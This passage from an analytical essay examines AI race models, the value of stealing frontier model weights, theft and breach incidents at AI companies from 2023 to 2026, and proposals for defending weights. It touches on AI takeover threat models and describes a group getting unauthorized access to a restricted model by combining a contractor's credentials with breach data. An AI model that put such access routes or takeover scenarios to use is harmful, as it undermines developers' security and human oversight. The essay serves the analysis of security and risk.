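where κ measures how much a month's head start improves the odds and π is the prize's share of everything the developers stand to gain. With three developers, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this comes to 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. That is 33 times what the common rule requires.

| Gan's case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
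|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three developers, no reward for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 18 months and the 75% in the first row are inputs that Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that racing developers would put half their compute into capability research. The model calculates the other rows. If the racing risk is 25% instead, the common rule reduces it to about 4%. If it is below about 12%, no value of κ produces the assumed race, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of catastrophe between 5% and 10%. The common rule is also extreme,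 since it nearly stops capability research for almost six years. A rule that limited the delay to a year would still leave a 47% risk.

In Gan's model, the share of the race's added risk that comes from the prize depends on whether the reward for speed or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the reward for speed first closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the prize accounts for only 39% of the gap, because the two forces multiply each other. The average of the two estimates is 65%, or 44% if the racing risk is 25%. The prize's share matters for security because protection from theft acts mainly on the prize, by letting a winner keep it.

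One developer slowing down does little in this model. If one of the three slows to the common rule's pace, the other two cut their research only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the risk falls to 57%. A voluntary promise to go slowly wouldn't last, because each developer would gain by breaking it. The White House Accord of September 2026 sets no limit on speed. If Gan is right, a smaller field would still need a binding rule.

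### What an extra developer adds

Gan proves that each developer demands more safety in return for a month's delay as the number of developers grows. The figure rises from 5.0% a month with two developers to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, so each races harder, up to the maximum of 95% of compute. The proof depends on the assumption that the total danger at a given research share is the same however many developers there are. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the change in incentives, but it implies that a newcomer makes every existing developer's models less dangerous, which is hard to believe of real systems.

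Alternatively, each developer's models may stay as dangerous as before when a newcomer arrives. In that case, Gan's formula has each developer racing at 7.5% a month with two developers, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. Each races slightly less hard beyond three because a head start helps less when there are many competitors. Total risk still rose with each developer Gan added, from one to five, because each was a new source of danger. Gan found this by calculation and has not proved that it always holds.

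In both versions, a newcomer can bring its own compute. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead divides a fixed pool of resources among the firms, and each firm splits its share between speed and safety. When more firms share the pool, more of it goes to speed and the resulting AI is more dangerous. The model fits cases where the total amount of compute is fixed and the question is how many organisations share it. It fits less well if security only keeps out a thief who already has chips, because those chips would still exist.

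Their model also has a critical number of firms, above which firms keep racing even though reaching human-level AI has negative expected value for them. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three authors work, that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources makes the result safer below the critical number, because firms can then pursue both speed and safety, but more dangerous above it. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain, which is a different policy from restricting everyone's compute.

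On their account, adding a cautious competitor can also help. A public project that put safety first would encourage private firms to slow down. Gan is less confident that caution spreads this way, and finds that rivals may even speed up in response to slight restraint if the prize is small compared with what else they have at stake.

### If developers published everything

In Gan's model, open source would remove both forces behind the race, which is the model's most awkward result for supporters of secrecy. If every developer published its capability findings immediately, all of them would work from the same frontier. Nobody could get ahead, so the prospect of a head start would no longer be a reason to hurry. Each developer's research would also advance everyone's models at once, so each would have to take into account all the danger it added. The developers would then slow to the pace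 of the common rule without anyone imposing it.

This is a strong argument against keeping algorithmic secrets, if its conditions hold. Gan gives three reasons why real releases don't meet them. Developers publish after a delay, which gives them a head start. They also keep some research private, and can still race on that. Finally, the model leaves out foreign rivals, who can read published findings too. A country that wanted only its own developers to benefit would still need security to keep foreigners from reading what those developers published.

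The result also assumes a fixed number of developers. Publishing everything would make it cheaper to become a developer, and the newcomers would add dangers. Gan counts only loss of control over AI as a catastrophe, so the model leaves out deliberate harm by people who use the published methods.

Theft, like publication, takes away a developer's head start. But theft gives the findings to one rival instead of everyone, and that rival can add its own secret progress and take the lead. Gan's proof does not cover that case.

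### Hidden progress and the temptation to cheat

Developers can also restrain each other by watching one another, which secrecy makes harder. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances at a steady rate and determines how capable a model can be without danger. If the more advanced firm exceeds that limit, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. They can race, or pace themselves and stay at the limit.

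The outcome depends on how great the danger is. When it is low, both firms make more money by racing, even after accounting for the risk of disaster, so they never settle into pacing. When it is high, a firm will slow down at least briefly even if its rival always races, so all-out racing cannot last. In between, each firm does what it expects the other to do, whether that is racing or holding back. When both hold back, the threat of a race deters each from speeding up.

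Fudenberg and Koh then let each firm hide its progress for a fixed time, as developers do when they use a model internally before releasing it. A firm that breaks away can now build a lead before its rival responds. In their illustrative example, where the danger is constant and in the middle range, pacing forever is worth 0.40 to a firm, relative to its starting profits. Breaking away is worth 0.34 if the rival sees it at once and races too, and 0.42 if the rival never finds out. The firms can therefore keep pacing themselves only if a breakaway would be detected soon enough. At low levels of danger they wouldn't pace themselves even with no delay, while at high levels they can do so however long the delay.

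This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams were safest when they knew nothing. In their model, however, teams choose a safety level once and can't respond to each other afterwards, so knowledge of a rival can only make a team more or less reckless. In a longer race, that knowledge also lets teams catch a cheat. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy could prevent teams from building the trust an agreement needs. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race? (2026)*, a two-player model of an international moratorium, includes a conjecture that more uncertainty about who is ahead would make a moratorium stable in more circumstances.

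The longer race is closer to how AI companies compete, so Fudenberg and Koh's result is the better guide to how secrecy would affect an agreement. Hiding a new model's existence, or how far its development has got, would make restraint harder. But a developer can guard its weights and still let outsiders know how capable its models are, so the result is not an argument against weight security itself. Fudenberg and Koh suggest having an independent evaluator such as METR follow a developer's internal progress.

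### How people behave in a simple race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to play a race in pairs, to test whether they behave as these models assume. They analysed 338 people from 172 pairs. Each person played a company and chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved the player forward one step and an unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one.

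The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them. But the winner could suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk that the experimenters set at 10%, 60% or 90% for different groups. A winner who had chosen unsafe development in half the rounds under the 60% maximum had a 30% chance of losing everything.

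People often chose unsafe development at every level of risk. From the second round on, they did so 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% of the time when it was 60% or 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. People's general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

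The finding about falling behind came from a later, exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen safety, each step that a player was behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. The evidence for this is thin, because the effect only just reached statistical significance and did not reach it when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. When a player had just made an unsafe choice against a safe opponent, being further behind slightly lowered the odds of another unsafe choice. The paper's title therefore overstates the finding. There was clearer evidence that players copied their opponents. An unsafe choice by the opponent roughly doubled the odds that a player would make one in the next round.

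If developers also copy each other, one careless developer could make the rest careless, and keeping it out would do more good than the weakest-link calculation implies. But the stakes in the game were small, and a setback affected only the player who had it. An unsafe choice could make the other player lose points or the prize, but it could not cause a disaster for both.

The experiment always had two players, so it did not test whether the number of players matters. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran a version with two to five language models as players. Unsafe choices did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players, and the pattern differed between models. The models could often recite the rules but were bad at keeping track of the race, so the results are weak evidence of how companies would act.

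### When a smaller field would be no safer

Security would change both the number of competitors and what they are racing for. The formulas show how much what they are racing for would have to change to cancel the benefit of having fewer competitors.

In Armstrong and colleagues' formula for teams that know nothing, μ/(*en*), enmity and the number of teams affect the result only through their product. At μ = 1, five teams with an enmity of 0.4 run the same 50% risk of disaster as two teams with an enmity of 1. Enmity would plausibly rise if a winner could shut its rivals out for good, because losing would then be worse. Security that reduced the field from five teams to two but also raised enmity from 0.4 to 1 would leave the risk unchanged.

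Gan's formula allows a similar calculation for κ, the value of a head start. Going from three developers to two reduces what each demands for a month's delay from 8.3% to 5.0%. The figure would return to 8.3% if κ also rose from 0.075 to about 0.13, meaning that a year's head start would multiply a developer's odds by 4.7 instead of 2.5. Nobody has measured how much the threat of theft lowers κ today, so it is unknown whether better security would raise it this far. The increase would have to be large, though, and a developer that can't steal from the leader may still catch up in other ways.

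All these models also treat every actor as a developer in the race. A thief who copies an AI model's weights but cannot train a successor isn't competing for the prize in the same way, yet can still cause a catastrophe with the copy. Stopping such a thief removes a source of danger, as in the weakest-link sum, though it also makes winning more valuable to the developers. The case for protecting algorithmic secrets is weaker, because unpublished methods give a developer the head start that Gan's competitors race for.

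Having fewer actors therefore reduces risk if each actor adds danger of its own, the remaining actors can still see one another's progress, and their gain from winning does not grow too much. The first condition seems safe to assume for organisations that run frontier models independently. The other two depend on how developers and governments design the security, and on how long a lead lasts once theft is no longer possible.

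## What a stolen model would do to the leader's margin of time

The length of a lead matters a great deal to people who plan to use it up. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes such a plan for a world where governments fail to agree on a global pause. The companies that take alignment (making an AI pursue the aims its developers intend) seriously would all pause for as long as their joint lead over the nearest company that doesn't, so a six-month lead would allow a six-month pause. They would "burn the lead" on alignment research, then release a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, just before that rival could.

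Alexander wants to save the lead for the end of the race because researchers could then work with AIs on the brink of superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give two reasons why that might help. Findings about weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones, and strong systems can do some of the research themselves. They list these among the arguments for racing, which they oppose. The same reasons imply that a month of lead is worth more late in the race than early, so a late theft would do the most damage.

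The plan also depends on the security of every company that joins the pause, because a rival that steals a model from any one of them catches up with the whole group.

American companies often justify their hurry by saying they must stay ahead of China. Harjas replies that their security is too weak for hurrying to keep them ahead. If China stole an AI that could do research better than people, the companies would lose the time their lead gave them to work on safety, just when they needed it most.

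### When the stolen model can do research

Stolen weights normally give a thief one working model but not the ability to build the next, unless the model can do the work of AI researchers. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner worries most about China stealing such a model just before an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AIs improve AI. China could then start its own, even if it had been far behind. Aschenbrenner thinks China might skip safety precautions to go faster, and that the United States would have to hurry too, even if it stayed slightly ahead.

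Weight security probably takes years to build, so a developer has to start before it has a model worth this much protection. One that starts too late will have to either risk losing its lead by pressing on with a model that China can steal, or use up the lead waiting for the security work to finish.

Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research. He argues that a 10% slowdown might hurt one company against its American rivals, but that the country would do better to keep 90% of its speed than to have everything stolen. Over three years, a 10% slowdown would set research back three to four months. That delay is worthwhile if it prevents a theft that would erase a year of the lead, but not if the rival was about to catch up anyway.

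### A worked scenario

A participant in an online debate about AI security gave figures for this in a scenario with two actors, X and Y, which can be countries or companies. X has an AI agent that can automate 90% of AI research and development. With all of X's compute, this agent could train a better one in about four months, and the better one could train something close to superintelligence in another four. X is unsure of these figures and gives an 80% chance that each step would take between two and eight months. Y knows less about X's work, so its range for X is one to sixteen months.

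Y has a fifth of X's compute. If Y also has the weights of X's agent, it needs about 20 months for each step. Y expects each of its steps to take between 10 and 40 months, while X allows for 5 to 80 months because it can't see Y's work clearly.

If X and Y are countries, each fears that the other's superintelligence would make its nuclear deterrent useless and let the other take over. Their leaders consider being taken over better than extinction, but perhaps not by much. Neither can check whether the other is keeping a promise to spend half its compute on safety. X can't rule out that Y will finish in five months, and Y can't rule out that X will finish in one month, so both hurry.

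Without the weights, Y would need about 18 months to build a similar agent, with an 80% range of 12 to 24. X could then count on 17 months, 12 before Y had the agent and 5 after. X could spread eight months of work over those 17 and put over half its compute into safety. It would also have 17 months instead of 5 to negotiate with Y, work out how each could verify the other's promises, and agree on how to share power.

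The scenario contains an error here, because 5 months is the low end of X's range for one step and Y has two to complete. If each step took only the 5 months X fears, Y would need 10 months with the weights and 22 without them. Theft shortens X's margin by 12 months whether we use the scenario's figure or the corrected one. How much those 12 months matter depends on Y's compute. The table shows how many months X can count on before Y finishes.

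| Y's compute as a share of X's | One step: weights stolen | One step: weights safe | Both steps: weights stolen | Both steps: weights safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hundredth | 100 | 112 | 200 | 212 |
| A tenth | 10 | 22 | 20 | 32 |
| A fifth | 5 | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| Half | 2 | 14 | 4 | 16 |
| Equal | 1 | 13 | 2 | 14 |

X expects to need eight months at full speed. Counting both steps, X has time to spare after a theft only if Y has less than a quarter of X's compute. If the weights are safe, X has time to spare even if Y has as much compute as X. A thief with a hundredth of X's compute would need more than 16 years, so the extra 12 months gained by protecting the weights would hardly change X's plans.

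These figures assume, as the scenario does, that a developer with half the compute takes twice as long. They also assume that Y would need at least 12 months to build the first agent, however much compute it had. A rival with very few chips would need far longer or never succeed, so theft would save it more time, but it would still be too slow to threaten X's lead.

The ranges probably make X's position look worse than it is. Much of the uncertainty is about how hard the two steps are, and they are equally hard for both sides. If Y could finish a step in five months with a fifth of X's compute, X could finish it in one month. X could therefore use up to 80% of its compute for safety and still tie with Y. That share would fall to 50% if Y had half as much compute as X, and to zero if they had the same amount. X would do worse than this if Y found better methods or had hidden some of its data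 centres.

Compute therefore matters more in this scenario than the 5 and the 17 suggest. Theft would erase most of the leader's margin only if the thief could nearly match the leader's compute. Aschenbrenner thought China might well be able to build more data centres and power capacity than the United States, and in that case a theft would end the American lead.

The fear on both sides also depends on what a winner could do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that the first country with human-level AI could dominate all the others. If they are right, the losers might eventually catch up, and losing would be much less frightening. They also think racing makes sense only for a country that is certain its opponent will race, and that nobody can be certain today. A theft would make it easier to be certain, because a government that knew its rival had stolen an automated researcher and had the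 chips to use it would find it hard to believe the rival meant to go slowly.

A long lead would not by itself make X careful. The scenario's author expected strong pressure on X to spend the time on safety if the rest of the world learned of its progress almost as it happened. If X worked in secret, the author was much more worried that it would try to grab power. So this argument for guarding the weights also depends on X being open about what its models can do.

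### A rival that cannot inspect the model

A critic in the same debate thought that weight security might make the race worse, because Y may assume the worst about a model it can't steal and inspect. Suppose two countries are level, but each sees a 30% chance that the other is well ahead. If being behind would be a disaster, each invests more to be safe. Each then sees the other's investment and adds to its own. Countries that can count each other's nuclear weapons can avoid some of this. The critic guessed that it would be best for the major powers to have access to each other's models, but was not confident about any of this and was unsure whether better security would help or hurt overall.

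Another participant pointed out that counting a rival's warheads doesn't give a country any warheads, whereas stealing a model to inspect it gives the thief the model. Unlike a warhead, a stolen model can also help to build the next one. A country with several thousand warheads gains almost nothing from more, while a country that stopped improving its AI might fall badly behind. The same participant thought that companies were underestimating how close their rivals were to superintelligence, in which case better information would alarm them.

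Y could learn what X's model can do without having the weights. Someone suggested that X let its rivals use the model through an interface, as customers do. The critic answered that Y could not be sure that the model was X's best or that X had not deliberately weakened it, but agreed that access would bring much of the same benefit if Y could verify both. Someone else thought that considerable effort could make verification good enough, and that spies might provide it anyway.

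The critic's worry fits the finding from formal models that hidden progress makes restraint harder to maintain. It is a good argument for letting rivals see capabilities, but a weak one for letting them take the weights. A stolen copy would reassure Y that X's current model was not decisive, but Y still wouldn't know whether X was training a better one. X would also have to treat Y as a closer rival from then on.

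### Does weak security discourage a sprint?

The critic also thought that weak security discourages a sprint by making victory worth less, but considered this a smaller benefit than the chance to inspect a rival's model. In *Hot Take*, Jordan doubted the same argument because investors did not behave as it predicts. OpenAI had just raised $40 billion explicitly to build human-level AI, even though Jordan thought a state could almost certainly steal its models. Investors may have expected to earn the money back before a theft, or they may not have thought about theft at all. Weak security did not visibly discourage them, so slightly better security seems unlikely to make them much keener.

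A reply in the debate describes how the leader could suffer the drawbacks of both weak and strong security. In this scenario, a company builds a model that makes AI research ten times faster, for commercial reasons and despite the risk of theft. China steals the model at once. The American government then secures the company, which protects later models but comes too late to preserve the lead. China is now close behind, and the United States races to stay ahead. China also can't inspect the later models, which creates the mutual suspicion the critic described.

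If the security had been ready earlier, the United States would have had a longer lead and a stronger position in negotiations. The reply considers one possible advantage of delay, that developers might have to pause to install the security. Its author doubted that they would, particularly if progress was fast. A pause would also probably come before the developer had the advanced AI that would make the time most useful.

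This sequence seems more realistic than comparing a world with perfect security to a world with none. Developers already build models they can't protect from a capable state, and governments are likely to demand strong protection once they see how much is at stake. Improving security now would mostly make that protection arrive sooner, and would have less effect on how much developers want to win.

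### When running a model costs more than training it

A thief saves the cost of training, but still has to pay to run the model. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argues that stolen weights would be worth less if developers got their improvements by letting models think for longer over each answer. Leaving out a few details, Ord's formula for the compute that a model uses over its lifetime is

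*C* ≈ *ND* + *C*_post + *dNI*.

*N* is the number of weights in the model, and *D* is the number of tokens of text it trains on. *C*_post is the compute used for later training. The last term is the compute used to run the model, where *d* is the number of questions it answers and *I* is the number of tokens it produces for each.

Ord suggests that a model like GPT-4 has about 10¹² weights, is trained on about 10¹³ tokens of text and uses about 1,000 tokens per answer. At that size, producing ten billion answers takes as much compute as the initial training. A thief who wanted that many answers would save about half of the total compute, ignoring later training. If each answer took 100 times as many tokens, the thief would save only about 1%.

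Ord considered a case in which initial training stayed at about GPT-4's level and all further progress came from longer thinking. The value of stealing the weights would then fall every year, because the cost of training an equally good model was falling about fourfold a year. Developers have since trained models well beyond GPT-4, which weakens this part of the argument, but a thief would still have to pay to run a stolen model.

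If running a model took a lot of compute, that would do little to protect the leader's margin from a thief with many chips. It would slow both sides equally, so a thief with a fifth of the leader's compute would still work at a fifth of the leader's speed. It would mainly hold back thieves with few chips. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the chips used to train a frontier model could run millions of copies of it. If each copy needed 100 times as much compute, the same chips could run only 1% as many, and someone with a few hundred chips could get very little research out of the model.

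They would also not protect against a thief who needed only a few answers. Ord estimates that a user with a single question could let the model think through trillions of tokens before the cost approached that of training. Another participant in the online debate argued that a small group seeking biological weapons might need the model only long enough to get a workable recipe. The critic had argued that a small thief was not very dangerous, because doing serious harm would take hundreds of millions of dollars of compute. That may be true of an AI takeover, the critic's main concern, but it does not seem true of weapons.

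Ord also describes a case that supports the opposite conclusion, in which developers use long thinking during training. A model thinks at length about many problems, and the developer trains a new model to reach the same answers directly. The new model then thinks at length, and the cycle repeats. Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero learned this way, starting from random play. After 40 days, its network was rated 3,055 without searching through possible moves, about the level of a human professional. With search, it was rated 5,185, far above any person.

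If language models can improve in the same way, the weights will contain the results of an enormous amount of thinking that the thief didn't pay for, which would make theft more valuable than it is now. Ord adds that developers could improve their models a great deal this way without outsiders knowing. Rivals would then have more reason to steal a model and to fear progress they couldn't see. Ord was not sure that the method would work for language models, and expected developers to use long thinking both in training and in everyday use.

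### Theft in simulated races

In a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, a stolen model quickly becomes outdated. China steals a model from the leading American company, which responds by closing many of the fast connections out of its data centres. Copying the company's next model, a file of about ten terabytes, would now take more than three months. AI progress is so fast that China would have time for only a few such thefts before much more powerful systems arrived.

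The writers found it hard to decide whether China should steal the later models too, but settled on a single theft, partly because China was by then only two or three months behind. A three-month theft is of little use to a rival that could build a similar model in the same time. A researcher who had commented on a draft came to think a second theft was more likely than not. Models were getting smaller and relied more on later training, so a thief might get much of the value by copying less data.

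Tabletop exercises put people in the position of X and Y. In one that began in 2018, players represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu, all trying to build transformative AI. After running it for nearly four years, the facilitators listed the critical role of cybersecurity as one of the recurring themes. But the rules of an exercise determine how often theft succeeds and how much the thief gains, so the games are better evidence that people under pressure will think of stealing than of how many months stealing would save them.

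### Competitors and holders of weights

A thief becomes a real competitor if the stolen model can do most of the work of improving AI and the thief has enough compute to use it for that, which is about a quarter of the leader's compute on the scenario's cautious figures. The thief must also have been well behind before the theft, because a developer already close to the frontier gains only a few months. Theft by a state with large data centres and mediocre models would therefore reduce the leader's margin most.

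Before models can automate research, the same state could save money and perhaps train its own models on the stolen model's answers, but the leader would keep most of its margin.

Even if a criminal group or a poor state stole an automated researcher, it would not become a competitor. It could still do great harm, but the leader would have no reason to cut safety work to stay ahead of it. If the thief passed a copy to a government with large data centres, however, the leader would have a new competitor and might not find out for months.

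## Thefts and breaches at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

Theft would hurt a leading AI developer most if the thief were a state with large data centres and the stolen model could do AI research. Nobody has publicly confirmed such a theft. In the incidents that have become public since 2023, outsiders obtained technical secrets or code, or used a model without permission.

| Incident | What outsiders obtained | Who obtained it | How it came out | Known gain to a rival |
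|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2022–23 | Over 2,000 pages on AI chips and data centres | Linwei Ding, an employee | A tip to Google's security staff | None |
| OpenAI, early 2023 | Staff discussions of new AI designs | A hacker, probably acting alone | A newspaper report in 2024 | None |
| xAI, 2025 | Confidential files, according to xAI | Departing employees, according to xAI | xAI's lawsuits | Alleged, not proved |
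| Anthropic, March 2026 | Source code of the coding agent Claude Code | Anyone who downloaded it | Outsiders noticed the code | Some insight, open to everyone |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | Use of the model Claude Mythos | Members of a private online forum | A source told Bloomberg | None |

### Linwei Ding and Google's supercomputers

Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. The documents described Google's custom AI chips, the network cards that link them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train a model, but they did not include model weights. To use them, a rival would still have had to get the chips made and build the data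 centre.

While still at Google, Ding discussed a senior job at one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors that he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's system, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, he had a former intern swipe his badge at Google's offices.

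Google caught him because of his pitch to investors. According to The Wire China, its security staff received a tip on 29 December 2023 about his activities in Beijing, then found hundreds of uploads in the logs of his work laptop, the earliest more than a year and a half old. His lawyers argued that the documents weren't really secret, because more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of them. The jury disagreed, but such wide access helps to explain how a mid-level engineer could collect so much.

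Prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft in March 2024. By the trial he faced fourteen counts, seven of them for economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government. A jury convicted him on all fourteen in January 2026. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence of that intent or knowledge and upheld the other seven, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

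Each remaining count carried up to ten years in prison. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, as Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

Prosecutors told the jury that the documents let Ding skip large parts of the design process for an AI supercomputer. His lawyer replied that Ding had never used them, shared them or tried to sell them. In his August ruling, Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. The reported evidence consists of plans and sales pitches, and nobody has pointed to a working supercomputer in China that resulted from them. There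 is no good reason to think this theft created a new competitor or brought an existing one closer to Google.

### Secrets at OpenAI and xAI

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest work. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker had taken details about the design of OpenAI's technology but had not reached the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board in April 2023. It did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken nothing about customers or partners, and it did not tell the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

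Nobody has shown that a rival learned anything from the forum. But Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expected algorithmic secrets to leak through employees' conversations, among other places, and a developer could use an idea it picked up this way with very little chance of outsiders detecting it.

Elon Musk's company xAI has accused OpenAI, an American rival, of benefiting from theft. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. A month later it sued OpenAI, claiming that OpenAI was hiring xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this. In February 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint against OpenAI but allowed xAI to amend it. She found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI had encouraged anyone to take files, or that the former employees had used them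 at OpenAI.

If xAI's accusations were true, the secrets would have passed between two companies that were already frontier developers. The number of developers would have stayed the same, and xAI would have lost part of its lead. Securing model weights does not stop departing staff from taking secrets with them.

### Claude Mythos, Claude Code and Hacktron

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding software flaws. Members of a private online forum were using it the same day. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), one of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and the group combined that person's credentials with information from a breach at another company.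 The story came out later that month, when a source described it to Bloomberg and gave it screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor or affected its own systems.

The group could put questions to Mythos, but there is no report that it had a copy of the weights. A developer can end this kind of access by cancelling the credentials, but it can't recall stolen weights. Before the access ends, an intruder can still do damage or collect answers for distillation. Bloomberg's source said that the group had not used Mythos for hacking, reportedly to avoid detection, and that it could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

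Anthropic had made two mistakes of its own in the weeks before. It had left details of Mythos in a publicly accessible database, which is how journalists learned that the model existed (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). Then, on 31 March, it accidentally included the source code of Claude Code, its coding agent, in a routine software update. Outsiders noticed within hours and copied the code widely. Anthropic blamed human error and said that no customer data had leaked.

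The code showed competitors how Anthropic turns a model into a working agent, but they still needed a good model to use with it. Because every competitor could read the code, it didn't give any of them an advantage over the others. In that respect, the mistake was more like publishing research than like theft.

In July 2026, three years after the forum intrusion, the security firm Hacktron got into OpenAI. Hacktron is not competing to build frontier models, so the intrusion matters mainly as evidence that outsiders could still get in.

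### Why the lack of a confirmed weight theft is weak evidence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, and none of the main incidents reported in 2026 is one. Weights have leaked, however. In March 2023 someone posted Meta's first LLaMA model online, about a week after Meta began sharing it with approved researchers. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked an older model. Both developers had already given the weights to outsiders, so the leaks are poor evidence about whether a thief could get them from a developer's own servers.

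Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may not know it has been robbed. If it does know, it may keep quiet, and a spy agency that stole the file has good reason to keep quiet too. OpenAI's forum intrusion stayed out of the news for more than a year. Google discovered the extent of Ding's uploads, and the public heard about the Mythos group, because somebody talked. Brundage notes that a hacked company may suffer no financial or reputational harm if the public never finds out.

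A rough calculation shows how little the silence should change anyone's mind. Suppose someone puts the chance that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights at 30%, and thinks that 20% of such thefts would have become public by now. Having heard of none, that person should lower the estimate only to

0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7),

or about 26%. If 80% of such thefts became public, the estimate would fall to about 8%. Both starting figures are invented, but the record of smaller incidents gives little reason to think that most thefts come out.

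The lack of public reports is somewhat better evidence that no company is selling a stolen model, because customers and competitors could compare it with the original and might recognise it. A government that used stolen weights only for its own research or hacking would be much less likely to be discovered.

### How well companies say they are protected

The companies do not claim that they could stop a determined state. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows their safety practices, compared the promises in three companies' published policies. Anthropic said it had put in place a standard that protected its model weights against most attackers. The standard did not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with state-level resources, or insiders who could request access to systems that process the weights. According to AI Lab Watch, the exception for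 insiders covered many people, and many attackers can hack an insider's account. Anthropic promised a later standard that would stop states, but gave no details.

OpenAI's policy did not specify which attackers its security should stop, and AI Lab Watch judged the policy's measures to be at RAND's level 2 or slightly better. Google DeepMind's policy only recommended security levels. These assessments are consistent with the *Financial Times* report that put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3.

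AI Lab Watch also argues that companies can't easily prove how secure they are, so each has reason to suspect the others of cutting corners. This makes it harder for them all to adopt strong security together.

### Brundage's case that weights can be defended

Brundage accepts that the companies' current plans would not keep out the most capable states, and doubts that it is worth trying to protect most algorithmic secrets. He sees a stronger case for protecting weights because, as RAND argued, the files are enormous and few people need access to them.

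The proposed defence is a data centre with only a few, narrow connections to the outside. Several people would have to approve any transfer of weights. Equipment at both ends of every cable would let through only approved kinds of data, up to a daily limit, and anything unusual would trigger a review. Guards would watch anyone who went near the chips. Well-funded teams would test the developer's security by repeatedly trying to break in.

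Brundage's precedents are nuclear weapons, which states guard closely while keeping them ready for use, and the private keys behind secure web traffic, which billions of people depend on. The second comparison is a bit too favourable, because the most important of those keys are tiny and are kept offline most of the time, while the weights of a popular model have to sit on thousands of chips that run all day to answer questions.

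The aim is to make stealing a model cost much more than training an equivalent one, which gets harder as training gets more expensive. Brundage expected training runs to soon cost more than Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged uranium enrichment in Iran and reportedly cost about a billion dollars. A state might then find even an attack on that scale worth the money. A country short of advanced chips may be unable to train an equivalent model at any price, so even a defence that is expensive to break might not deter it.

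Brundage thinks no company could accept a security measure that halved the speed of its research, and that requiring security clearances for everyone would exclude many foreign researchers whom American developers depend on. Governments could help by paying for shared research, particularly on confidential computing, which uses hardware to protect data while a chip is processing it. When Brundage wrote, soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, the available versions of confidential computing could not handle models of the size that companies sold.

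The incidents since 2023 fit Brundage's distinction fairly well. Secrets and access got out through employees, a contractor and an internal forum, and nobody is known to have copied a closed model's weights from a developer's data centre. This is weak evidence, because outsiders don't know how often a capable state has tried to steal weights. But if Brundage is right, good security would limit how many organisations hold a copy of a given model but do much less to stop its methods from spreading.

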